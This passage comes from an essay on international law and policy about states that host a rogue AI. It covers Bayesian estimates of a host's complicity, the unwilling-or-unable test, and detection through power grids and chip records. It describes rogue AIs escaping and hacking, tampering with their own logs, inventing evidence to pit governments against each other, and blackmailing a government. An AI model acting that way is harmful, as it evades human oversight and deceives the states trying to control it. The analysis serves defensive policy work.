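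The first fact is that the AI stayed for a long time at a site close to the security service. The analysts put the probability of this at 0.9 if the host is a partner or tolerates the AI, and at 0.8 if it is willfully blind. They put it at 0.2 if the host is unable to detect the AI, because a service that close to the site would usually have come across something odd.

The second fact is that the host's leaders seem astonished in intercepted private messages when the news breaks. The analysts give this a probability of 0.1 if the leaders knew about the AI, whether as partners or as tolerant hosts, 0.6 if they had avoided confirming a suspicion, and 0.9 if they had no idea.

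The arithmetic is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary host states divided in the starting proportions.

| | Active partner | Tolerant | Willfully blind | Unable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts at the start | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Likelihood of the long stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hosts that fit the first fact | 90 | 180 | 240 | 80 |
| Share of those 590 hosts | 15% | 31% | 41% | 14% |
| Likelihood of the leaders' surprise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
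| Hosts that fit both facts | 9 | 18 | 144 | 72 |
| Share of those 243 hosts | 4% | 7% | 59% | 30% |

The long stay counts against inability, which falls from 40% to 14%. The surprise counts against knowledge, so the combined share of partners and tolerant hosts falls from 46% to 11%. Willful blindness is the most likely degree, at 59%, because only it fits both facts reasonably well. But that is still far below the certainty that the Court required in *Corfu Channel*.

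A tolerant host is twice as likely as a partner before the two facts are considered and still twice as likely afterward, because each fact is equally likely under either degree. A hundred more facts of this kind wouldn't separate the two degrees either.

The results also depend on the likelihoods. The host's leaders might have faked their surprise if they suspected that foreigners were listening. If the analysts therefore raise the likelihood of apparent surprise from 0.1 to 0.5 for a partner or a tolerant host, the final figures become 13, 26, 41 and 21%, and the chance that the host knew rises from 11% to nearly 40%. Judge Zoričić disagreed with the majority in *Corfu Channel* about likelihoods too. He accepted most of the facts but thought they could quite easily have arisen even if Albania was innocent.

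The method also assumes that each likelihood takes into account the evidence already used. If three newspapers report the leaders' surprise and all rely on the same intercept, their reports are one piece of evidence. An analyst who multiplied by its likelihood three times would become far too confident.

### Facts that separate neighbouring degrees

A fact helps to separate two degrees only if it is much more likely under one than the other. The table lists some such facts for each neighbouring pair, along with an alternative explanation that investigators would need to rule out.

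| Pair | Facts that would separate them | What else might explain the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Partner or tolerant | The host transferred money, hardware or electricity to the AI, or warned it of an inspection | The office that made the transfer didn't know about the AI |
| Tolerant or blind | Officials read conclusive proof, or secretly monitored what the AI was doing | The officials didn't understand or believe the proof |
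| Blind or unable | The host refused a tip, ordered staff not to look, or turned down expert help | The host distrusted the source, or had a legal reason not to search |

Suppose the foreign government in the example had offered the host a file naming the data centre, and the host's cyber agency had refused to accept it. The analysts think the probability of a refusal is 0.5 if the host was a partner, tolerant or blind, but only 0.05 if it was merely unable to detect the AI. Adding the refusal to the other two facts gives probabilities of 5% for a partner, 10% for a tolerant host, 81% for a blind one and 4% for an unable one. The ratio of blind to unable has risen from 2:1 to 20:1. A partner is still half as likely as a tolerant host, because both are equally likely to refuse the file.

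Then suppose an accountant reveals that a ministry has been secretly paying the data centre's electricity bills. The analysts put the likelihood of this at 0.6 for a partner and 0.03 for each of the others, where a ministry might have paid for unrelated reasons. The figures become 52, 5, 41 and 2%. A partner is now ten times as likely as a tolerant host, but willful blindness remains a serious possibility at 41%. The payments show that the state helped the AI, but not that anyone involved knew what it was. A message in which the ministry discussed who was using the data centre would now be more useful than more bills.

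Tolerant and blind hosts may be the hardest pair to separate, because they differ only in what officials had confirmed. Evidence of tolerance would include precautions that make sense only if the host knows about the AI, such as quietly disconnecting the national power grid from the data centre the AI uses. A foreign government could also send the host proof so clear that anyone who read it would know about the AI. That can't show what the host knew before, but it makes willful blindness much harder to maintain afterwards.

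Comparing how the host acted in other cases can help test most of the alternative explanations. If the host turned down the file about the AI because it distrusted the foreign government, it should also have turned down that government's files about drug smugglers. If a privacy law prevented the search, the same law should have stopped the police from searching other data centres on weaker grounds.

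### Where the starting figures come from

Analysts who agree about every piece of evidence can still reach different conclusions if they start from different probabilities. The next table applies the first two facts, with the same likelihoods as before, to four sets of starting probabilities. Each set lists the percentages for partner, tolerant, blind and unable, in that order.

| Analyst's initial view of the host | Starting figures | After the long stay and the surprise |
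|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 4, 7, 59, 30 |
| No opinion | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 11, 11, 57, 21 |
| Trusting | 2, 8, 10, 80 | 1, 4, 24, 72 |
| Hostile | 60, 30, 5, 5 | 47, 24, 21, 8 |

The hostile analyst still thinks there is about a 71% chance that the host knew, while the trusting one puts it below 5%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. Arguing about the intercepts would not bring them closer, because they disagree about something else.

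Better evidence narrows the gap between the two analysts. If the host refused the file, the trusting analyst's probability of inability falls from 72% to 20%, and willful blindness becomes the most likely explanation at 67%. The hostile analyst still thinks the host is probably a partner, because the refusal doesn't help distinguish between the degrees this analyst started with.

Canfil's method could provide more principled starting figures, at least for state-backed hacking. He would estimate how likely each state is to sponsor hackers before looking at the technical evidence from a particular attack. The estimate depends on how closely the hackers' aims match the state's, how much support they would need, and how much the state stands to gain compared with what it would lose if caught. He wants to reduce false accusations, which he thinks are a real danger because so many states have both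 the motive and the means.

An analyst could ask similar questions about a host's interest in a rogue AI, but the answers would be little more than guesses, since there are no known cases of a state protecting one. An analyst who gives a country a high starting estimate because of its bad record with inspectors also shouldn't count that record again as new evidence. It seems best to show results for several starting estimates, as the table does, and to be suspicious of any conclusion that only a hostile analyst would reach.

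### A man in a house and an AI in a data centre

A large AI should leave much more physical evidence than a fugitive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and suggests monitoring power grids to find large data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says suppliers' records could also reveal hidden sites, because a data centre needs many specialized parts besides its chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s.

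All three papers cover how to catch states that secretly develop AI in breach of a treaty, so they focus mostly on whether a site exists. If a state is hosting a rogue AI, the same records could also show which officials approved the site's grid connection and at what price. The host's help to a large AI might therefore be easier to document than help to bin Laden would have been, and such help best distinguishes a partner from a tolerant host.

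The most useful records may date from when the site was built. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater data centre would be much easier to detect during construction than once it was running, though maintenance might still reveal it. But if a rogue AI moved into an ordinary data centre years after it opened, the building permits would show only that the government had approved an ordinary business.

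Koopmanschap and Barten warn that satellites may fail to detect systems smaller than 10 megawatts. They also report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but that hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), secret AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because it needs relatively few chips, and chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

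This makes a long stay weaker evidence that the host knew. Neighbours can notice a tall stranger behind a high wall, but an AI on a few rented servers could run unnoticed for years next door to the security service. In the example, the analysts might then raise the likelihood of a long stay to 0.8 for an unable host and 0.9 for a blind one. The first fact would move the starting figures only from 10, 20, 30 and 40% to 10, 21, 31 and 37%. A small AI's long stay would therefore be very little reason to say that the host must have known, though people who remember Abbottabad will be tempted to say so.

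How much evidence an AI leaves outside the host's control also depends on how it runs. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) compares several arrangements. An AI that runs entirely on its operator's own machines is almost invisible from outside, and the only external record may be complaints from people it has dealt with. An AI that uses a commercial model over the internet to reason contacts the model's provider at every step. If the provider is in another country, the host can't keep the evidence of that contact to itself. The Court's reason in *Corfu Channel* for relying more freely on inference would then be weaker, because the victim might be able to get direct proof of what the AI did, though probably not of what the host knew.

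Digital records are also easy to lose or falsify. Bollinger and colleagues note that some business customers can switch off a provider's logging or have stored records deleted. An AI might alter its own logs. Records made by the core of the operating system are harder for an AI to tamper with, but only someone with access to the machine can read them. In a host state's data centre, that may be the state itself, which could withhold the records or destroy the disks.

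The host could also delete the AI. If it wipes its servers just before inspectors arrive, they may find only empty disks, whereas after bin Laden's death investigators could still interview his widows, read his letters and measure his house. A host that had honestly removed a dangerous system might also leave only empty disks. An honest host would have good reason to keep an isolated copy and its logs, and to show them to outside experts. Failing to do so is some evidence against a host, but an honest government might well be frightened enough to erase everything before considering the need for evidence.

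Britain had a similar worry about the Corfu mines, so it swept the channel against Albania's wishes. It argued that it had to secure the mines before Albania or whoever had laid them could remove the evidence. The Court unanimously held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, and observed that a right to seize evidence in this way would in practice belong to the most powerful states. But it still relied on what the sweep had found. A state that broke into a host's servers to save the logs might likewise obtain useful evidence and face a legal complaint.

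A host could also refuse to produce its logs on grounds of national security. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld some of its ships' orders, citing naval secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it from the refusal. But the Court had other evidence of how the ships had behaved, whereas a host's logs may be the only record of what its officials knew about the AI.

Even a surviving copy of the AI would be hard to trust as evidence. Investigators could question it as often as they liked, and its files might include conversations with officials, but it might have invented those conversations to protect its host, or to start a quarrel between two governments that would otherwise cooperate against it. Bin Laden's letters were more trustworthy, and the closest equivalent for an AI would be routine records that a utility, a chip supplier or a foreign cloud company made before anyone suspected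 anything, and kept on computers the AI couldn't reach.

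## What other states may do, and how the degree changes the answer

A government under attack from a rogue AI may have to respond before it knows what the host state knows. The right response depends on how complicit the host is, and the wrong one can do damage. Threatening a host that doesn't know about the AI wastes its goodwill, while sharing intelligence with an active partner may reveal to the AI what its pursuers have found.

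### A response for each degree

If the host state can't detect the AI, the victim state can tell it where the AI is running, send engineers, and lend it the tools to check their findings. The host can then shut the AI down itself, which avoids most of the legal problems of foreign action. The host may not want foreign engineers in a data centre that also holds its tax records, but a team from a neutral country might ease that worry.

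A willfully blind host has already passed up chances to find out, so an offer of help is not enough. The victim should name the building, attach its evidence and demand an inspection by a deadline, with foreign experts present if the host lacks its own. The deadline has to be short because a month would give a capable AI plenty of time to move. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped models did all their hacking within about four days. A few days should be enough for the host to let a team into a building.

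The demand also helps distinguish inability from tolerance, because an honest host state that only lacked the means to act will probably accept. A state that reads the evidence and does nothing is tolerating the AI from then on.

A tolerant host has decided that removing the AI would be worse for it than leaving the AI alone, and other states have to change that calculation. They can penalize inaction with sanctions, such as an end to chip sales, or offer inducements that make removal easier to accept. If the host fears that the AI will attack its power grid in revenge, engineers who can protect the grid may be worth more to it than money. Another state could replace the rent that the AI's front company pays, but that would give other governments a reason to keep an AI until somebody paid them to remove it. In Byman's account, Saudi Arabia cooperated much more after bombings at home, which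 suggests that evidence that the AI is already inside the host's banks might persuade the host faster than threats or payments.

An active partner benefits from the AI and will end the partnership only if it expects to lose more by continuing. Threats probably work best before the partnership begins, so states could announce in advance what they would do to a government they caught supplying a rogue AI. A government that expects to keep its help secret may ignore the announcement, which is a reason to fund detection as well. Once a partnership has begun, the government needs to know that giving up the AI would reduce its punishment, or the threat gives it no reason to do so. Deterrence is also a poor fit for a government that the AI is blackmailing, because that government needs protection first.

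### Measures that suit every host

The players in RAND's four 2025 exercises faced a similar choice, though their uncertainty was about who had attacked. They couldn't both confront China and ask for its help against a rogue AI. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. Players in every exercise therefore asked for better ways to trace such attacks.

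The players also looked for "no-regret" measures, worth taking whoever was responsible. Smith and colleagues report that these included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Once the players learned that they were facing a rogue AI, they discussed ways to attack it, ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

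This is modest evidence. Only about fifty people took part, and in one exercise nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Everyone played an American official, so nobody had to decide how a host would react. The results show what informed people in Washington would want, which might not work.

A victim state that is unsure what the host knew can still protect itself at home without settling the question. It can block traffic from the data centre, repair the flaws the AI has been using, cancel stolen passwords, freeze the front company's accounts at domestic banks and warn other likely targets. These steps might be enough against a small AI, but they would not stop one that finds new flaws faster than defenders can repair the old ones.

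### What the law allows short of force

Consent solves most of the legal problems. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, an act that would otherwise violate a state's rights is lawful if the state validly consents and the act stays within the limits of that consent. With that consent, a foreign team could enter the data centre, copy the logs and delete the AI. The consent has to come from someone authorised to speak for the state, so a police chief's agreement probably isn't enough.

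Without the host state's consent, other states can still take unfriendly steps that break no legal obligation, such as ending voluntary aid or refusing visas. Lawyers call this retorsion. It requires no proof that the host did anything wrong, so it is useful when the evidence is weak.

A state can go further by taking a countermeasure, an act that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a trade agreement, in response to another state's wrongful act. The countermeasure must aim to make the wrongdoer comply with its obligations, be proportionate to the injury, and end once the wrongdoer complies. It may not involve force. The injured state should normally demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate first, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that misjudges the situation acts at its own risk.

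Countermeasures are therefore available against a host that breached a duty by tolerating or helping the AI. They are probably available against a willfully blind host too, at least if it ignored a specific warning and so failed in its due diligence. A host that had no reasonable way of detecting the AI has breached no duty, so a countermeasure against it would be unlawful.

Hacking into the host's servers to delete the AI is harder to classify. Governments disagree about whether a remote intrusion that does little damage violates sovereignty. If it does, the victim could call the deletion a countermeasure. But a countermeasure should push the host to do its duty, and here the victim has done the job itself. The plea of necessity may fit better, because it doesn't depend on any wrongdoing by the host. But it requires that the victim had no other way to avert the danger, which would be hard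 to show if the victim had never asked the host to act.

### The unwilling-or-unable test

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force against another state's territory. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, lists three exceptions: consent by the territorial state, authorization by the Security Council, and self-defence. Self-defence requires an armed attack or, on a widely held view, an imminent one. According to Terranova, most states would accept that a cyber operation is an armed attack if it kills or seriously injures people or significantly damages property.

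As far as press reports show, none of the AI escapes of 2026 did harm on that scale. A rogue AI that steals data or cryptocurrency would give its victims no right to use force against anyone. It is also unsettled whether an AI that acts on no one's behalf can commit an armed attack.

If it can, the victim may want to strike the AI inside a country that did not itself attack anyone. Under the unwilling-or-unable test, the victim may do so without the host's consent if the host will not or cannot stop the threat. The test comes from disputes about armed groups. Terranova finds the argument, explicit or implied, in South Africa's defence of its action in Zambia in 1980, Israel's in Lebanon in 1981 and Turkey's in Iraq in 1996.

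Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former State Department lawyer, wrote the best-known treatment of the test. She thought states had been using it without saying what it required, and in *Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks 2012) she tried to spell out the requirements. In her view, the victim should prefer the host's consent or cooperation to acting alone. It should ask the host to deal with the threat and give it adequate time to do so. It should also reasonably assess the host's control over the area and any plan the host proposes, and consider the host's past behavior. Deeks says the victim need not ask if it has strong reasons to think that the host is colluding with the group or might tip it off. Deeks (2013) applies the test to cyber conflict, which is probably the nearest precedent for a rogue AI.

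The test's two words don't match the four degrees. "Unwilling" covers partners, tolerant hosts and, with some stretching, willfully blind ones. "Unable" describes a host that can't stop the threat, but a government that has never noticed an AI may be able to cut off its electricity once it learns which building the AI is in. If the government is warned and acts, it is neither unwilling nor unable, and the victim has no right to intervene. The victim therefore nearly always has to ask an honest host to act before intervening itself.

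Lawyers have argued for years about whether the "unwilling or unable" test is law. *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, by Deeks and a co-author, reports that a growing number of states accept it. The United States and Britain officially accept it, and Australia, Canada and Turkey relied on similar language when they attacked the Islamic State in Syria. Syria objected, and Mexico and Brazil have since criticized such expansions of self-defence at the United Nations.

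Kevin Jon Heller, also a law professor, is one of the test's most persistent critics. In *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (Opinio Juris, 2015), he argues that no consistent state practice supports the test, and that Deeks was wrong to count Jordan, Qatar and others as supporters just because they bombed the Islamic State in Syria. Customary law also requires states to act out of a sense of legal obligation. In *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (Opinio Juris, 2015), Heller points out that Deeks herself admits she found no cases in which states clearly said they followed the test for that reason.

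Deeks traces the "unwilling or unable" test to the law of neutrality, under which a country at war may act on neutral territory if the neutral state won't or can't keep the enemy from using it. Heller rejects that legal basis in *Ashley Deeks' Problematic Defense of the "Unwilling or Unable" Test* (Opinio Juris, 2011). Brunnée and Toope conclude in *Self-defence against non-state actors* (2018) that the test lacks consistent and widespread support.

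In *Unable or Unwilling*, Ruys (2019) thinks that counting supporters partly misses the point, and that a right of self-defence on the territory of a state that has done nothing wrong could fit with the rest of the law. Countermeasures require wrongdoing by the state they target, but necessity does not. This makes such a right more coherent, though it doesn't show that states have accepted it.

An article in Just Security describes the practical objection that supporters of the test have not explained what happens to the host's own right of self-defence. If an innocent host's soldiers may lawfully shoot at the intruders, and the intruders may lawfully shoot back, the law no longer does much to prevent a war between them.

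Terranova would remove "unable" from the test. She is writing about terrorists who use AI as a weapon, and she expects the poorest countries to be the least able to stop them, so the test would mostly permit intrusions into those countries. The same is probably true of rogue AI. But her change would leave a victim state without a remedy in the rare case where a host honestly tries to stop an AI that is killing people abroad, fails, and then refuses help. Some lawyers would let the victim act in such cases but make it compensate the host for the damage. That seems a better compromise, and having to pay would give the victim another reason to ask the host first.

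### The decision not to tell Pakistan

American officials planning the 2011 raid on Abbottabad had no proof that Pakistan's leaders knew where Osama bin Laden was. They weren't even sure he was in the house, and President Obama later put the odds at about 50-50. Panetta, the CIA's director, told Time magazine soon after the raid that the White House had rejected a joint operation because the Pakistanis might have alerted the targets.

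That fear was reasonable even if Pakistan's government was innocent, because a single sympathetic officer could have ruined the operation with a phone call. A few weeks after the raid, the Americans gave Pakistan the locations of two bomb-making workshops near the Afghan border. The militants had left both by the time Pakistani troops arrived, but Pakistan denied tipping them off.

Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the raid on the principles he had laid out in a speech the year before, which, as Terranova notes, included the unwilling-or-unable test. Koh argued that bin Laden was a lawful target in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and still posed an imminent threat. He didn't say whether Pakistan was unwilling or unable, and neither word fits very well. The United States hadn't asked Pakistan for help, so it didn't know whether Pakistan was willing, and the Pakistani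 army could have surrounded a house. But the Americans doubted that Pakistan could keep a secret. Deeks's exception for hosts that might tip off the target covers this, but an attacker could easily abuse it, since almost any government might leak.

Pakistan's foreign ministry protested against the bin Laden raid as an unauthorized unilateral action and said it must not serve as a precedent. Two UN human rights experts asked the United States to disclose whether the plan had allowed for his capture. But the Security Council welcomed the news of his death, and few governments condemned the raid. That probably reflects their view of bin Laden more than their view of the law. A state that raided a data centre to remove an AI few people had heard of should not expect the same tolerance.

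The raid could also have gone much worse. Pakistan scrambled fighter jets too late to intercept the helicopters. If the jets had been quicker, the forces of two nuclear-armed countries might have fired on each other.

The United States never established that Pakistan's government had sheltered bin Laden, and never formally punished it for doing so. In July 2011 it withheld about $800 million, more than a third of Pakistan's annual US military aid, but one of the main reasons was that Pakistan had sent American military trainers home. In May 2012 a Pakistani tribal court sentenced Shakil Afridi, a doctor who had helped the CIA look for bin Laden, to 33 years in prison. In response, a US Senate committee voted to cut aid by $33 million, $1 million for each year of his sentence. By late 2013 the United States was releasing more than $1.6 billion in aid that it had held up.

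One reason for this restraint was that the American army in Afghanistan depended on supply routes through Pakistan, which Pakistan had closed for seven months after NATO air strikes killed 24 Pakistani soldiers in November 2011. A state hosting a rogue AI could expect similar restraint if its accusers depended on its ports or chip factories.

### Telling the host or acting alone

The choice Washington faced can be put in numbers, though the ones here are purely illustrative. Suppose that a leak would cost the victim 100, because the AI would escape with all its copies and files. A successful joint operation would cost 5. Acting alone would cost 40, which includes the legal complaints, the damaged relations and the risk of a fight. If *p* is the probability that the host leaks, the expected cost of telling it is

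100*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 95*p*

This is less than 40 if *p* is below 35 ÷ 95, or about 37%.

The earlier Bayesian example ended with an 11% chance that the host knew about the AI and a 59% chance that it was willfully blind. If only a host that knows would leak, the probability of a leak is 11% and the expected loss from telling the host is about 15. If a willfully blind host would leak too, the probability rises to 70% and the expected loss to about 72.

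The decision thus depends less on whether the host knew than on what a willfully blind government does once it is told. Such a government may have no loyalty to the AI. It may only have wanted to avoid an awkward decision, and might be relieved to have foreign help. But a minister who relies on the data centre's revenue could easily warn the owner a day ahead. With these losses, telling the host is better if no more than about 40% of willfully blind hosts would leak.

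The cost of acting alone matters just as much, as the next table shows. The other two costs are the same as before.

| Cost of acting alone | Tell the host if a leak is less likely than | Best choice if a leak is 11% likely | Best choice if a leak is 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | Tell | Act alone |
| 40 | 37% | Tell | Act alone |
| 80 | 79% | Tell | Tell |

Deleting the AI remotely from a weak country's servers might belong in the first row. Sending soldiers into a nuclear-armed state belongs in the last row or beyond it. By that reasoning, the United States should perhaps have told Pakistan about the raid in advance, unless it thought a leak was nearly certain or cared enough about bin Laden to rate his escape far above 100.

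The victim can also make a leak less likely or less harmful. It might tell only the head of government, an hour before the operation, and ask her to cut the data centre's outside connections before anyone else finds out. With those connections cut, the AI can't escape, even if an official warns it.

### Whether to punish a host for not knowing

How states treat one host will affect what others do. If states excuse willful blindness, governments will choose it. But if they treat every host that finds a rogue AI as though it had known all along, governments will be afraid to report what they find.

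Suppose a government suspects that a rogue AI is running in its largest data centre. If it looks, finds the AI and reports it, it loses 10 in revenue and embarrassment. If it doesn't look, there is a 30% chance that another country will find the AI. Looking is then worthwhile only if the government would lose more than about 33 (10 ÷ 0.3) by being caught. If other states also impose a penalty of 20 on a government that reports, because they assume it had known for months, it loses 30 by reporting, and the loss from being caught would have to exceed 100. Other states can therefore deter willful blindness with a much smaller penalty if they are lenient towards governments that report.

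This is an argument for punishing willful blindness about as severely as toleration, while showing leniency to governments that come forward. Active partnership should carry a heavier penalty than blindness or toleration. Otherwise, a government that already tolerates the AI or avoids learning about it would face no added penalty for selling it electricity. Accusers can also mistake confusion for deliberate avoidance, so it seems wise to punish blindness only if the host ignored a specific warning or there is direct evidence that it chose not to look.

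A partner could exploit the leniency by pretending to discover its AI when other states were about to find out. To limit this, states could give full leniency only to a government that reports before anyone warns it, and partial leniency to one that acts promptly after a warning. They could also require the government to hand over the logs, and could withdraw the leniency if they found evidence there that it had been helping the AI.

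Byman objected to the all-or-nothing American list of state sponsors of terrorism on similar grounds. A listed state gets little credit for reducing its support, and a state that is too useful to list faces no penalty. He wanted policy to recognize passive sponsorship as well. A list of states that host rogue AIs would have the same defect, made worse because the list might include ignorant hosts. A public assessment that gave each host's degree, the evidence and what the host could do to improve its standing would be fairer, but easier to politicize because officials would have more judgments to make.

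Healey would demand that a state stop a cyber attack from its territory before anyone has traced who launched it. He thought governments had become too preoccupied with technical attribution, when policymakers needed to decide which state to hold responsible. This approach is attractive for a rogue AI because it could take months to find out who built the AI or whether anybody controls it, but the host state can shut down the servers immediately.

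Healey's approach works well as a basis for demands, because other states can ask a host to cut the power even if it isn't guilty of anything. It works less well as a basis for punishment, because a host that has just learned of the AI has had no chance to act, and Healey's own scale distinguishes governments that can't stop an attack from those that choose not to. The best use of his proposal is probably to make the first demand quickly, then judge the host mainly by its response.

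### Copies in other countries

A raid that would end the threat from a single copy may do almost nothing about an AI running in thirty countries, though the legal objections and the risk of a fight are just as great. The raid may also alert the other copies.

A coordinated operation against all thirty copies would avoid this, but each host government involved adds another chance of a leak. If each government were only 5% likely to leak, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). To keep the overall risk below the 37% in the earlier example, each government would have to be less than about 1.5% likely to leak. Cloud companies that operate in many countries might be better partners, since one company could suspend accounts in all of them at once.

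One host can still matter more than the rest. It might have the only data centre large enough to run the AI at full strength, or the only government willing to protect it. If the other countries deleted their copies, the AI could spread again from the protected one. Pressure on a partner becomes more valuable as the other hosts delete their copies, and it may also deter other governments from taking the partner's place. A military strike on the partner makes little sense while twenty-nine other copies are running.

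### The US–China incident channel

The players in all four RAND exercises wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any crisis began. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed on a similar channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

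Two months later, the channel was still mostly a promise. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, again described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what they would be or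 when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent also said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one trigger for an alert through the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He adds that both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.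 A rogue AI that was quietly renting servers would not meet that threshold until it caused such harm.

The channel also seems better suited to escapes than to hosting. Bessent spoke of each side warning the other about incidents involving its own models. If the United States warned that an AI had escaped from an American laboratory, it would be reporting its own problem, and China would have every reason to welcome the warning. But a warning that an AI was running in a Chinese data centre would sound like an accusation, and might reveal how American spies found it. To be useful then, the channel would need a routine way for either side to request an inspection without alleging complicity, and an agreed deadline for the other to answer. Even so, it would connect only two governments, and a rogue AI could be running in a country that belongs to no such arrangement.
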